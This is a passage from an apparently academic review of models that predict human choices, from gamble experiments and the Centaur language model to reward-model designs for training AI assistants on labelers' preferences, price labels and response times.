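A player who takes the first option that comes to mind doesn't need to rank the options, but the order in which they come to mind may already partly rank them. If past success makes an option come to mind sooner, that order contains information about value, much as a learned policy does. If practice alone makes it come to mind sooner, as in the repetition model of habit, a player who has rehearsed a poor pass for years will think of it first. Researchers could test which explanation is right by having players practise one pass more often while another succeeds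 more often, then checking which comes to mind first.

Stopping at the first good option can also be the best choice for someone who computes utilities, because delay can make things worse. A defender closes the gap while a player compares passes, and a fire grows while its commander thinks. The two explanations predict different behaviour when delay does less harm or the stakes rise: someone who weighs the benefit of more thought against the harm of delay should consider more options, while someone with a fixed rule should still stop at the first good one.

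## Predicting human choices from large datasets

Researchers who study commuters or fire commanders seldom know which options those people considered. In an online experiment, researchers can set the options and collect choices on thousands of problems, which is enough to compare many theories. They usually fit each theory to some of the choices and test it on the rest, because a flexible model can match almost any data it was fitted to. But even if a theory predicts new choices well, people may not choose in the way it describes.

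### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Influential earlier studies of choices between gambles used only a few dozen problems. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 problems for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They trained neural networks to predict how often people chose each gamble, and restricted each network so that it could learn only one kind of theory.

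The most restricted network had to follow expected utility theory. It could learn any utility curve for money, but it had to weight each outcome by its stated probability. Another network could also learn how much weight people give to each probability, as in prospect theory. A more flexible one could use any formula for a gamble's value, so a $10 prize might count for less in a gamble that could also pay $100, but it still had to value each gamble without any information about the other. The unrestricted network received both gambles together, so a $10 prize could count for less because the other gamble offered $100. It could also learn cycles of preference, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

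| Model | What it can learn | Majority choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | A utility curve and a weight for each probability | 82.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Any formula that uses both gambles | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | How to combine two utility curves and two sets of weights, given both gambles | 84.2% |

The network that could use any formula to value each gamble, but had to value them separately, improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. Letting the network use both gambles at once produced the largest improvement. Still, the unrestricted network would correctly predict the majority choice in only about 34 more of 1,000 new problems than expected utility with a well-chosen utility curve.

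Peterson and colleagues conclude that the value people give to a gamble depends on the gamble it is compared with. Their predictions of people's choices hardly improved when a payoff's utility could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but improved a lot when it could depend on the payoffs in both gambles.

Some of this improvement may have another explanation. Prospect theory did especially badly when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Suppose one gamble is a coin flip between $11 and $12, and the other is a coin flip between $9 and $10. The difference in value is small, so a model with fixed values and constant noise predicts many mistakes. But people may see immediately which gamble is better, as Savage's boy does with his two bicycles. To predict this, a network needs information about both gambles, even if each gamble's value never changes.

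The mixture of theories uses a fixed error rate for such easy problems. For the rest, it blends two utility curves, one of which gives extra weight to losses, and also blends two ways of weighting probabilities. Although the blend depends on both gambles, the model still assigns each gamble a number. It predicts almost as many majority choices as the unrestricted network.

The amount of data also affects which theory predicts choices better. Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, predicted choices better than the original with about as many problems as earlier experiments had used, but worse with more problems.

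### Adding theory to machine learning

With less data, networks need theory to predict choices well. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to predict choices between gambles, including choices people made after seeing the results of earlier ones. Teams could train their models on 210 problems and then had to predict choices on 60 new ones.

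The organisers scored each model by its equivalent number of observations. A score of 20 means the model predicts a new person's choices about as well as the average choices of 20 other people. The winning entry scored 23.7. The runner-up, which used no machine learning, scored 22.7, which was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no psychological theory scored 15.2 and came 16th out of 20.

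Both top entries relied on a model called BEAST (best estimate and sampling tools), which combines each gamble's expected payoff with the results of four kinds of mental simulation. In this model, people care about both the average payoff and how often they would regret their choice. For example, a 10% chance of $100 pays $10 on average, but anyone who chooses it over a certain $9 will regret it nine times out of ten. Calculating the chance of regret requires knowing both options.

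Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with older theories on choices without feedback. They tested each theory's predictions alone, then gave them to a standard machine-learning program, a random forest, along with a description of each problem:

| Theory | Score alone | Score with a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Cumulative prospect theory with random errors | 7.2 | 7.6 |
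| Cumulative prospect theory without errors | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

The priority heuristic's score is very poor, but prospect theory does nearly as badly when, like the heuristic, it has to predict that everyone makes the same choice. Comparing 6.1 and 3.7 in the last column is fairer and still favours prospect theory.

Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) call the winning combination BEAST-GB in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*. GB stands for gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. On two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than dozens of existing behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted choices well in experimental settings it had not been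 fitted to. Theory can therefore improve predictions even when data are plentiful. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes another way to use theory, by training a network on choices simulated by a theory before training it on real ones.

But a theory can improve a program's predictions without being true. Plonsky and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a program built from decision trees would gain just as much from a version of BEAST with every prediction reversed. If BEAST predicts that 80% of people will choose a gamble and the reversed version predicts 20%, the program can learn to turn one figure into the other. The theory helps the program by distinguishing problems on which people behave differently.

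The best-performing theory also varies from test to test. *Beyond analytic bounds* contrasts BEAST's success in two competitions with a comparison of 58 published models on other data, where a variant of cumulative prospect theory best predicted individual people's choices.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

These models only predict choices between gambles. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues set out to build a single model for many kinds of experiment. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta that predicts the next piece of a text. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the model further on these transcripts, but only to predict people's responses, not the instructions around them. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged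 and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were missing from the training data. We can convert their scores into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the response a person actually made:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without extra training | Specialised psychological models |
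|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the familiar experiments that had one, but the comparison gave it some advantages. Centaur received a transcript of each person's earlier choices and could adapt to their habits, while the specialised models used the same settings for everyone. In the three-option task, the specialised model had to use settings from a two-option task and did little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

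### Predicting an answer and explaining it

Critics doubt that these results bring psychologists closer to a theory of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur predicts behaviour without specifying any mechanism behind it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing people's behaviour is a sign that a model shares their cognitive mechanisms.

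Orr and colleagues point out that the same training method could probably fit data no human would produce, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about how people think. Another of their examples, the reinforcement of actions that earn no reward, is less convincing. They write that no serious theory allows this, but the repetition model of habit does.

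Once trained, Centaur makes predictions that are more specific to people than this objection implies. In an experiment with four economic games, it predicted 64% of human players' responses but only 35% of an artificial player's. This shows that the trained model has learned patterns in human behavior, but not that it produces them the way people do.

Another criticism is that Centaur's tasks differ from the ones people did. In one experiment, people had to press a button when they saw one colour and hold back when they saw another. Centaur received a written account of the colours and responses, and had to fill in the next response. Orr and colleagues note that nobody has given people the written version to see whether they behave the same way. Some transcripts also include response times. Centaur can produce a plausible time, such as 381 milliseconds, without its own calculation taking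 that long. In a drift diffusion model, the process that produces the choice also determines the response time.

Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, even though they had not trained Centaur on brain data. To make these predictions, they fitted a separate formula for each person and brain region. Orr and colleagues reply that both the brain and the model have to represent the task, so some of their activity will be related even if they solve it differently. The improvement over Llama shows that the extra training added information useful for predicting brain activity, but not which calculations Centaur and the brain have in common.

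### Using a network to improve a theory

An accurate network can still help researchers find a better explanation. When a simple theory mispredicts a choice, the person may have made a random slip, or the theory may be missing something. If a network predicts the choice correctly, it is more likely that the theory is missing something. *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) used this idea to study moral reasoning.

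Binz and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which four experts of differing accuracy had rated two products as good or bad. A simple rule called tallying picks the product with more positive ratings. Another, called take-the-best, follows the most accurate expert who rates the two products differently. A language model produced the hypothesis that people tally and use take-the-best only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more accurate expert had rated it good. The researchers therefore blended the two rules, and the blend fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

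If take-the-best contributes 80% of the blend and tallying 20%, positive ratings from the four experts are worth 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 in the researchers' formula. A product approved only by the best expert therefore scores 1, while one approved only by the third and fourth scores 0.7.

Binz and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that people combine simple rules instead of adding up weighted ratings. But their blend is itself a weighted sum, and it fits better than the one they rejected because that one's weights were fixed at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. We can learn from the experiment how much weight people give each expert, but not whether they combine two rules or add up scores.

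### An automated cognitive scientist

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, automated the search for theories of such choices. Their system, AutoCog, uses a language model and starts with two theories written as computer programs. It repeats the following steps:

1. Propose experiments on which the two theories disagree, and check by simulation that the results could separate them.
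2. Recruit people online and collect their choices.
3. Compare those choices with choices simulated by each theory.
4. Revise or replace the theory that did worse.

Jagadish and colleagues first tested AutoCog on simulated participants whose rule they knew. When these participants made no random errors, the better of AutoCog's two final theories usually reproduced their choices almost perfectly. But when a language model rated how closely the final theories matched the true rules, the average score was only 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Although this average includes the weaker theories and a language model is an imperfect judge, the result suggests that different rules can produce similar choices.

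The researchers then ran AutoCog with human participants from the website Prolific. Each run had ten experiments with 25 people each. In one run, the experts gave products graded ratings, such as 4 out of 5, and participants could see how accurate each expert was. The system started with take-the-best and tallying, which both ignore how far apart two ratings are. It ended with a weighted sum in which ratings have diminishing returns, so raising a rating from 0 to 1 adds more to the sum than raising it from 4 to 5.

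This theory's squared error averaged 0.018, compared with 0.128 for take-the-best and 0.148 for tallying. Its predictions of the share of people choosing a product were typically off by about 13 percentage points, compared with 36 and 38 for the older rules. The comparison gives the new theory an advantage, because the system had developed it using the same ten experiments. AutoCog's other final theory also had an error of 0.018. In that theory, people add up the accuracies of the experts whose ratings reach some threshold. The researchers preferred the diminishing-returns theory because more than half of the threshold theory's predictions were close to 50%.

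The researchers then tested the diminishing-returns rule on new people, using predictions registered in advance. In one experiment, 50 people faced problems on which this rule and an older one predicted different choices. Their choices matched the diminishing-returns rule more often than the older rules, by 26 percentage points for a plain weighted sum, 36 for tallying and 27 for take-the-best.

The second experiment, with 100 people, tested the shape of the curve. Suppose two equally accurate experts give product A ratings of 1 and 4, and product B ratings of 0 and 5. The totals are equal, but if people value each rating by its square root, A scores 1 + 2 = 3 and B scores 0 + 2.24 = 2.24. In problems like this, people chose the product that, like A, had the advantage at the low end 58% of the time.

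The researchers also added the same amount to all the ratings that mattered, which should weaken a preference if returns diminish. The share choosing the favoured product fell from 77.4% to 74.5%. The drop was significant on the planned one-sided test, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.3 to 6.1 percentage points, so the evidence is weak.

Neither experiment directly tested the threshold theory, which could explain both of the last two results. Someone who accepts any rating of at least 1 would choose product A, because A passes twice and product B only once. Someone with a threshold of 5 would choose B, and someone with a threshold between 2 and 4 would be indifferent. A slight preference for A could therefore mean that low thresholds are more common than very high ones. Adding 3 to every rating would also weaken the preferences of people with low thresholds, because every rating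 would then pass.

AutoCog's results are good evidence that people take into account how large ratings are, at least when an experimenter shows the ratings as numbers and asks which product is better. They are weaker evidence for a smooth curve. They can't establish that people work out a score for each product, because Tversky proved that adding up differences expert by expert would lead to the same choices.

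### Looking for values inside a network

The same ambiguity applies to a network that predicts choices accurately. It could calculate a score for each option and compare the scores, or it could compare payoffs with payoffs and probabilities with probabilities, then combine the results. Peterson and colleagues designed one of their networks to value each gamble separately, so it had to use scores. An unrestricted network can use either method or a mix of the two.

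We can partly distinguish these possibilities from the network's predictions. Under the logistic rule, if three options have fixed values, the choice probabilities for two of the pairs determine the third, as in the earlier example of 73%, 73% and 88%. A network provides exact probabilities, so researchers can check this for thousands of sets of three. A network that fails the check doesn't use fixed values with this rule, although it could still have fixed values and treat some comparisons as easier than others. Even if it passes, it might still be adding up differences between attributes.

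A theory that lets an option's value change with the alternative is even harder to rule out. As Hayden and Niv warned, such a theory can fit any choices unless researchers specify in advance how the context changes the values.

Otherwise, they have to look inside the network. They could keep one gamble the same, vary the other, and search for internal activity that follows the value of the first gamble throughout, as Padoa-Schioppa and Assad did with monkeys and juice. But the network's input already contains the payoffs and probabilities, so a complicated formula applied to the activity could calculate the value even if the network never does. If a simple formula that only adds up activity also worked for new gambles, that would be better evidence that the network has combined payoffs with probabilities.

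The network might still not use this value to choose, so researchers would also have to change the value and see whether the choices change. They could copy the activity that seems to represent value from a run with a better gamble into a run with a worse one. If the network compares whole values by the logistic rule, the odds of choosing the altered gamble should rise by the same factor whatever the alternative is. Copying this activity between two gambles of equal value to the network should make no difference, even if one offers a likely small prize and the other an unlikely large one. If the network compares attributes instead, activity that represents a comparison of probabilities should change when the other gamble's probability changes.

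Centaur would suit such a test because it processes text in order. Its activity at the end of the first option's description can't depend on the second option, so any value encoded there would exist before the two are compared. Researchers would still need to check that the choice depends on this value, because the model can also use the separate payoffs and probabilities directly when it predicts the response.

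Finding that Centaur computes a value for each option would show how Centaur predicts choices, but not how people make them, because another network could predict the same choices without computing values. Researchers could build one network that has to score each option and another that can only compare attributes, then look for problems on which their predictions differ. If the two networks always predict the same choice, researchers could give each a rule for when to stop gathering evidence and test which one better predicts people's response times.

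## Designing learned models of human choice

A neural network can predict people's choices well without anyone knowing how it does so. A designer can instead decide in advance what a model's predictions may depend on. The model may score each option on its own, let each score depend on the other options, predict only which of two options a person will choose, or take account of the person's earlier choices. Each design excludes some of the choice patterns that psychologists have found, and each needs different data.

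### One score for each option

Companies that develop AI assistants mostly use one score per option. They show people, known as labelers, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to predict these choices, and then train the assistant to write responses that score highly. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, with each response's score r in place of its utility:

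P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.9, the model predicts that a labeler will choose A 65% of the time. In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.44 if the labeler chooses A and 1.04 if the labeler chooses B.

With this design, one comparison per pair is enough for training, and ranking 100 responses takes only 100 scores. The model can reproduce a stable ranking and people's tendency to choose more consistently when one option is much better. But because each option's score stays the same whatever the alternatives are, the model can't reproduce the attraction effect or preference cycles.

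Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 88% of the time. The formula turns 88% into a difference of 2, so A would have to score 2 more than B, B 2 more than C, and C 2 more than A. These differences add up to 6, but the differences around a loop always add up to zero, whatever the scores are:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

The best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. A larger network or more data would not help.

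### Scores that depend on the other options

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an option's score change with the menu. Each option has a basic score, plus an adjustment for every other option present, another for every pair of other options, and so on. The model then applies the Luce rule to the adjusted scores.

Suppose two phones both have a basic score of 0, so buyers split evenly between them. We then add an inferior phone with a basic score of −3, which raises the score of the phone it resembles by 0.4. That phone's share rises from 50% to 59%, as in the attraction effect. A negative adjustment from a similar option gives the similarity effect, and a positive one from a pair of extremes gives the compromise effect. The model can also fit a cycle, because A can score highly next to B and poorly next to C.

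Without limits, such a model can fit any choice probabilities, which makes it as circular as the context-dependent values that Hayden and Niv criticise. On a menu of ten options, each option has 511 possible adjustments, one for each combination of the other nine. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the designer cap the number of other options that can jointly affect a score. In data on shopping trips around San Francisco, a model with a cap of two fitted almost as well as one with no cap.

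Accounting for context improved predictions only slightly on about 81,000 journeys in London. A simple model with fixed scores gave a typical probability of 42% to the form of transport that people chose. A more flexible model that still ignored the alternatives reached 51%, and the context-dependent model reached 53%. Even the last two percentage points may not be a true context effect, since people with a fast train nearby may differ in other ways from people without one. To learn context effects reliably, a designer needs data in which the same options appear on many different menus, preferably assigned at random.

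Ordinary reward models rarely have such data. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) warns that existing feedback methods assume a third option never changes the preference between two others, but finds this flaw less pronounced when labelers compare responses in pairs.

### Predicting only which option wins

A pairwise network takes both options as input and outputs the probability that one beats the other. It can fit cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, and it can learn that Savage's boy finds two bicycles easier to compare than a bicycle and a pony. But comparing every pair among 100 options takes 4,950 predictions, and each prediction may depend on which option comes first. The network also has no rule for choosing from three or more options, so it can't model how adding a third option changes a choice.

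Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduced the cost with a general preference model, which gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the smallest version, A has the numbers a₁ and a₂, B has b₁ and b₂, and

score of A against B = a₁ × b₂ − a₂ × b₁

The logistic curve turns this score into a probability. Let A be (2, 0), B be (−2, 1) and C be (0, −1). A against B scores 2 × 1 − 0 × (−2) = 2, and B against C and C against A also score 2. Each option therefore beats the next 88% of the time, the cycle that the Bradley-Terry formula could not fit. If the second number is 1 for every option, the score becomes a₁ − b₁, so the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

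On four sets of cyclic comparisons, the general model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. The Bradley-Terry model could get at most 67% right, because any fixed ranking gets at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle wrong. The researchers constructed these cycles from an AI's ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, so the test shows that the general model can learn cycles, but not that people have them.

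Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a version with two numbers per response can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. They fixed this by adding an ordinary Bradley-Terry score to the cyclic part. On a benchmark in which models pick the best of four responses, their combined model averaged 71.0% with one base network, compared with 70.1% for both Bradley-Terry and the general preference model. Removing one of the combined model's constraints raised a larger version to 71.3%, so differences of this size are hard to interpret. We would expect small gains if strong cycles are as rare in individuals as the gamble experiments suggest.

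### When labelers disagree

Cycles are more plausible in pooled data, because the majority preferences of just three labelers can form a cycle even when each labeler's ranking is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can match the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly attributes cycles in language models' own choices to a mixture of consistent orderings.

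Pooling different people's preferences causes problems even without a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard training combines them by the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up ranks. As with the three flats, adding up ranks can reverse the order of two options when a third is removed. A reward model's ordering of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses were in the training data.

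*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to compare two options directly, without giving each a score. It then looks for a policy that, by the network's predictions, wins at least half the time against any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move with probability one third.

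In one of their examples, there are three responses and three types of people. The first type prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. Each type is indifferent between the other pairs. When the types are about equally common, the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 94 of 300 people are of the first type and 103 are of each of the others. A Bradley-Terry model then gives A a slightly higher score than B or C, so an assistant that maximises the score always produces A. The Nash policy produces A and B 34% of the time each, and C 31%. If a few people change type, the Nash policy changes slightly, but the score-maximising assistant may switch to always producing a different response.

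Munos and colleagues consider the mixture more faithful to a diverse population. That is reasonable for an assistant that can't tell its users apart, but it doesn't make the mixture a model of how anyone chooses. Its proportions come from the size of the majority for each pair of responses, not from how often people pick each response when they see all three. A designer who could identify the types of people in the population could give each person a response they like. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying the types requires rankings of three or more responses.

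### A policy with a repetition term

None of these designs uses a person's earlier choices. Following the repetition model of habit, a designer can give each action the score

a × current value + k × link strength

where the link grows each time the person takes the action in that setting, and a and k set how much value and repetition count. Consider again the commuter who takes the bus on 90% of mornings. Suppose that the train is better by 0.5, that a is 1 and k is 3, and that the links are 0.95 for the bus and 0.05 for the train. The bus is then ahead by −0.5 + 3 × 0.9 = 2.2, which gives 90%. If the commuter moves to a new town, where neither link exists yet, the model predicts only 38% for the bus. A model with one fixed score per option would still predict 90%.

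To fit this design, a researcher needs each person's choices in order, with a record of the setting. Some choices should also have a cause other than taste, such as a strike or a discount, because otherwise the researcher can't tell a lasting preference from a habit. Anonymous single comparisons can't be used to fit it. It is also risky for the model to count choices it makes on a person's behalf as the person's own, because each choice would then strengthen the next.

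| Design | Can reproduce | Can't reproduce | Data it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per option | A stable ranking, and more consistent choices when options differ more | Cycles, context effects, habits | Choices between pairs | More data can't fix what it leaves out |
| Score that depends on the menu | The same, plus cycles and context effects | Habits | The same options on many menus | Fits almost anything unless the designer limits it |
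| Winner of each pair | Cycles, and easy and hard comparisons | Effects of a third option, habits | Many different pairs, including complete sets of three | Many predictions, and no rule for larger menus |
| Policy with a repetition term | Repeated choices, and slow changes after a reward loses value | Cycles and context effects, unless its values allow them | Each person's choices in order, some with outside causes | Easily mistakes taste for habit |

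Designers can combine these features, for example by adding links to scores that depend on the menu. For single choices between two familiar options, one score per person is a sensible starting point. An extra term is worth adding only if it improves predictions of new choices.

### When a ranking says too little

Critics of reward models also make the opposite complaint, that comparisons show which response is better but not by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training procedure using only such comparisons can always find the best available assistant.

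Suppose a developer must choose between two assistants that differ on only two prompts. Assistant A avoids a dangerous error in a medical answer, and assistant B writes a neater poem. Labelers prefer A's medical answer and B's poem. If the medical improvement is worth 10 to the developer and the neater poem is worth 1, A is better. If the values are reversed, B is better. The labels are the same in both cases, so a procedure that uses only the labels must make the same choice both times and will be wrong once.

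The problem doesn't arise if one available assistant gives the best response to every prompt. The theorem also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A developer could ask people which assistant they prefer overall, or offer them gambles between improvements. Their choices between gambles would give a cardinal scale if they follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Whitfill and Slocum mention gambles for future work.

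The Bradley-Terry formula is used to estimate how much better one response is than another from how often people choose each. But nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula would give both improvements about the same importance. Most datasets also contain only one label per pair, so the choice frequencies are unknown.

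The researchers therefore asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 prices, and the labelers reported that naming a price took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. The researchers then trained models so that the difference between the two responses' scores matched the price.

In their most direct test, labelers said which of two simple models they preferred overall, where the models differed on three prompts. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83%. The whole advantage comes from the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed. In those cases, training on prices favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and training on choices 33%, with ties counted as correct for both.

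The results were more modest for a full language model. Training on prices led it to produce the preferred response 51.6% of the time, hardly more than the 51.1% from training on choices. With each case weighted by its price, the figures were 56.7% for prices and 52.8% for choices. Training on choices did better on matters of style, by 67% to 56%. These results are what we would expect if prices direct training towards the improvements labelers care about most and away from minor ones.

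The labelers never paid the prices they stated, and stated prices change with context. People often price one bet above another but choose the other when asked to pick between them. They also offered more to avoid the same electric shocks when they had more money or when the other shocks were mild. A labeler who has just priced ten trivial improvements may therefore offer more for a moderate one than a labeler who has just priced ten major ones. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's prices by their standard deviation, which corrects for some labelers offering more than others but not for these shifts within a session.

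Context-dependent prices can still contain useful information, as the 48 disagreements suggest. A designer could measure the effect of context by showing the same pair of responses alongside different responses and checking how much the price changes. A simpler scale may also capture some of the strength of a preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), labelers said whether a response was slightly or much better, then judged some pairs again later. They preferred the same response 74% of the time if they had called it much better and 59% if they had called it slightly better, though this is based on only 75 comparisons.

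### Response times as training data

The time labelers take to choose is another clue to how strongly they prefer a response. The drift diffusion model predicts the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry formula, so a designer can add response times without giving up the usual model of choice. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the drift diffusion model in this way to train reward models on both choices and response times.

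The extra information matters most when labelers disagree. Suppose 70% prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 5 units. On average, B is better by 0.8 units. But if everyone follows the logistic rule, 51% of labelers choose A, so a reward model gives A the higher score. In the drift diffusion model, stronger preferences lead to faster decisions, so the labelers who choose B take about a third less time on average than those who choose A.

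*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that a designer can recover the average preference by giving fast choices more weight, even if each anonymous labeler answers only once. The proof's main assumption is that everyone waits for the same amount of evidence, which provides a common unit for comparing people. This assumption is doubtful, since a careful labeler with a strong preference can take as long as a hasty one with a weak preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on choices between rewards at different delays. Standard datasets for training assistants don't record response times, although *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even experiments run for other purposes often have usable time stamps.

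*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) sorts each labeler's comparisons by response time and trains the model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. Sorting within each labeler avoids comparing a slow labeler with a fast one. With simulated times, this method needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry model to perform equally well. The paper's experiments with language models used agreement between labelers instead of response times, so they don't show that real response times would help.

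Real response times are likely to be messier. A labeler may spend most of a minute reading two long responses and only a second deciding. People also choose faster when they like both options a lot, and a practised choice can be fast because it is a habit. A designer who uses response times should at least compare responses of similar length and leave out choices the person has made many times before.

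### Imitating choices or serving interests

A model meant to imitate people should reproduce their habits and their susceptibility to decoys, but a model meant to help them may not need to do either. Suppose a commuter takes the bus out of habit when the train would be better. A model used to forecast how crowded the buses will be should predict that the commuter takes the bus, while an assistant planning the commuter's journey might suggest the train.

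On one view, whether a model should reproduce human errors depends on its intended use. Researchers who try out experiments on a model such as Centaur want the errors left in, as do shops that forecast sales. An assistant should correct them, because otherwise a seller could steer it towards an expensive product by listing a plainly inferior one beside it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a correction of this kind, in which developers look for cycles in the labels and then change or give less weight to comparisons that contradict a trusted reward model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tests whether rewording the question or showing labelers extra information leads them to choose more as the algorithm assumes.

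On the opposing view, even an assistant should stay close to what people choose, because its designer has no independent way to know their interests. The designer needs a standard to call a choice an error, and that standard may be wrong. If a cycle comes from three labelers who each have a consistent ranking, correcting it overrules one of them even though none of them made a mistake. A habit, such as fastening a seatbelt, may also suit the person who has it. And the commuter may like the bus, in which case the model has mistakenly treated a preference as mere repetition.

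People's own reports don't always establish which of their choices were mistakes. Tversky's student first called his cycle a mistake and then defended the rule behind it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI responses and justify each choice. In 200 cases, the page showed the rejected response as the one they had selected, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. This shows that people will often endorse a choice they never made, but not that their original choices were arbitrary, because the swap came after they chose.

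The case for correction is strongest when a person is missing something they clearly want, such as a faster route they don't know about, and weakest when the only sign of an error is that their choices violate an axiom. An assistant can often leave the decision to the person. For example, it can predict that a commuter will take the bus and still mention that the train is faster.

### Testing a model

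Accuracy on new pairs is not enough to test a model for either aim. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, the accuracy of a small reward model fell by less than one percentage point. With 16% reversed, the average score difference between better and worse responses halved. People's inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, labelers who judged the same pair again preferred the same response 68% of the time overall. If every pair were equally hard and the answers independent, each labeler would have given their usual answer about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so even a perfect model would predict only about 80% of the labels.

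To test whether one score per option is enough, a designer can ask the same people to compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, then train a score model and a pairwise network without the A and C answers. If the score model predicts those answers as well as the network does, the network's extra flexibility isn't needed. Each person should see each pair several times, with other questions in between, because pooling answers across people can hide or create cycles. Some triples should include one comparison that is much easier than the others, as with the pony and the two bicycles.

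A decoy test offers the same two options with and without a third that is plainly worse than one of them. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) applies this design to language models. A model meant to serve people should give the same answer both times, while one meant to imitate them should change its answer only where people do. Decoys often have no effect on people who can see or taste the options, so a model that changes its answer for every decoy is also a poor imitation. The designer therefore needs human answers to the same questions.

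The effect of surrounding amounts needs a similar check. The designer can have the model pick the certain sum worth as much as a gamble, first from a list of low sums and then from a list of high ones, and see whether its answer shifts as people's did. Comparing the answers directly is safer than fitting a utility curve to each set, since the fitting can distort the curves. Spacing the sums unevenly would also show whether the model's answers depend on a sum's position in the range or on its rank.

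The last test is to make a familiar outcome worse. Suppose the commuter's bus becomes slower and loses one unit of value. If the designer has added a repetition term but left the weight on value at 1, the predicted share of bus journeys falls from 90% to 77%. A model with one score per option predicts the same fall, so adding repetition alone doesn't make the predicted choices less sensitive to the change. If practice has also reduced the weight on value to 0.2, the share falls only from 93% to 92%. The designer should compare these predictions with people's choices after a few repetitions and after many, because researchers have struggled to show in the laboratory that extra practice makes people less sensitive to a devalued reward.
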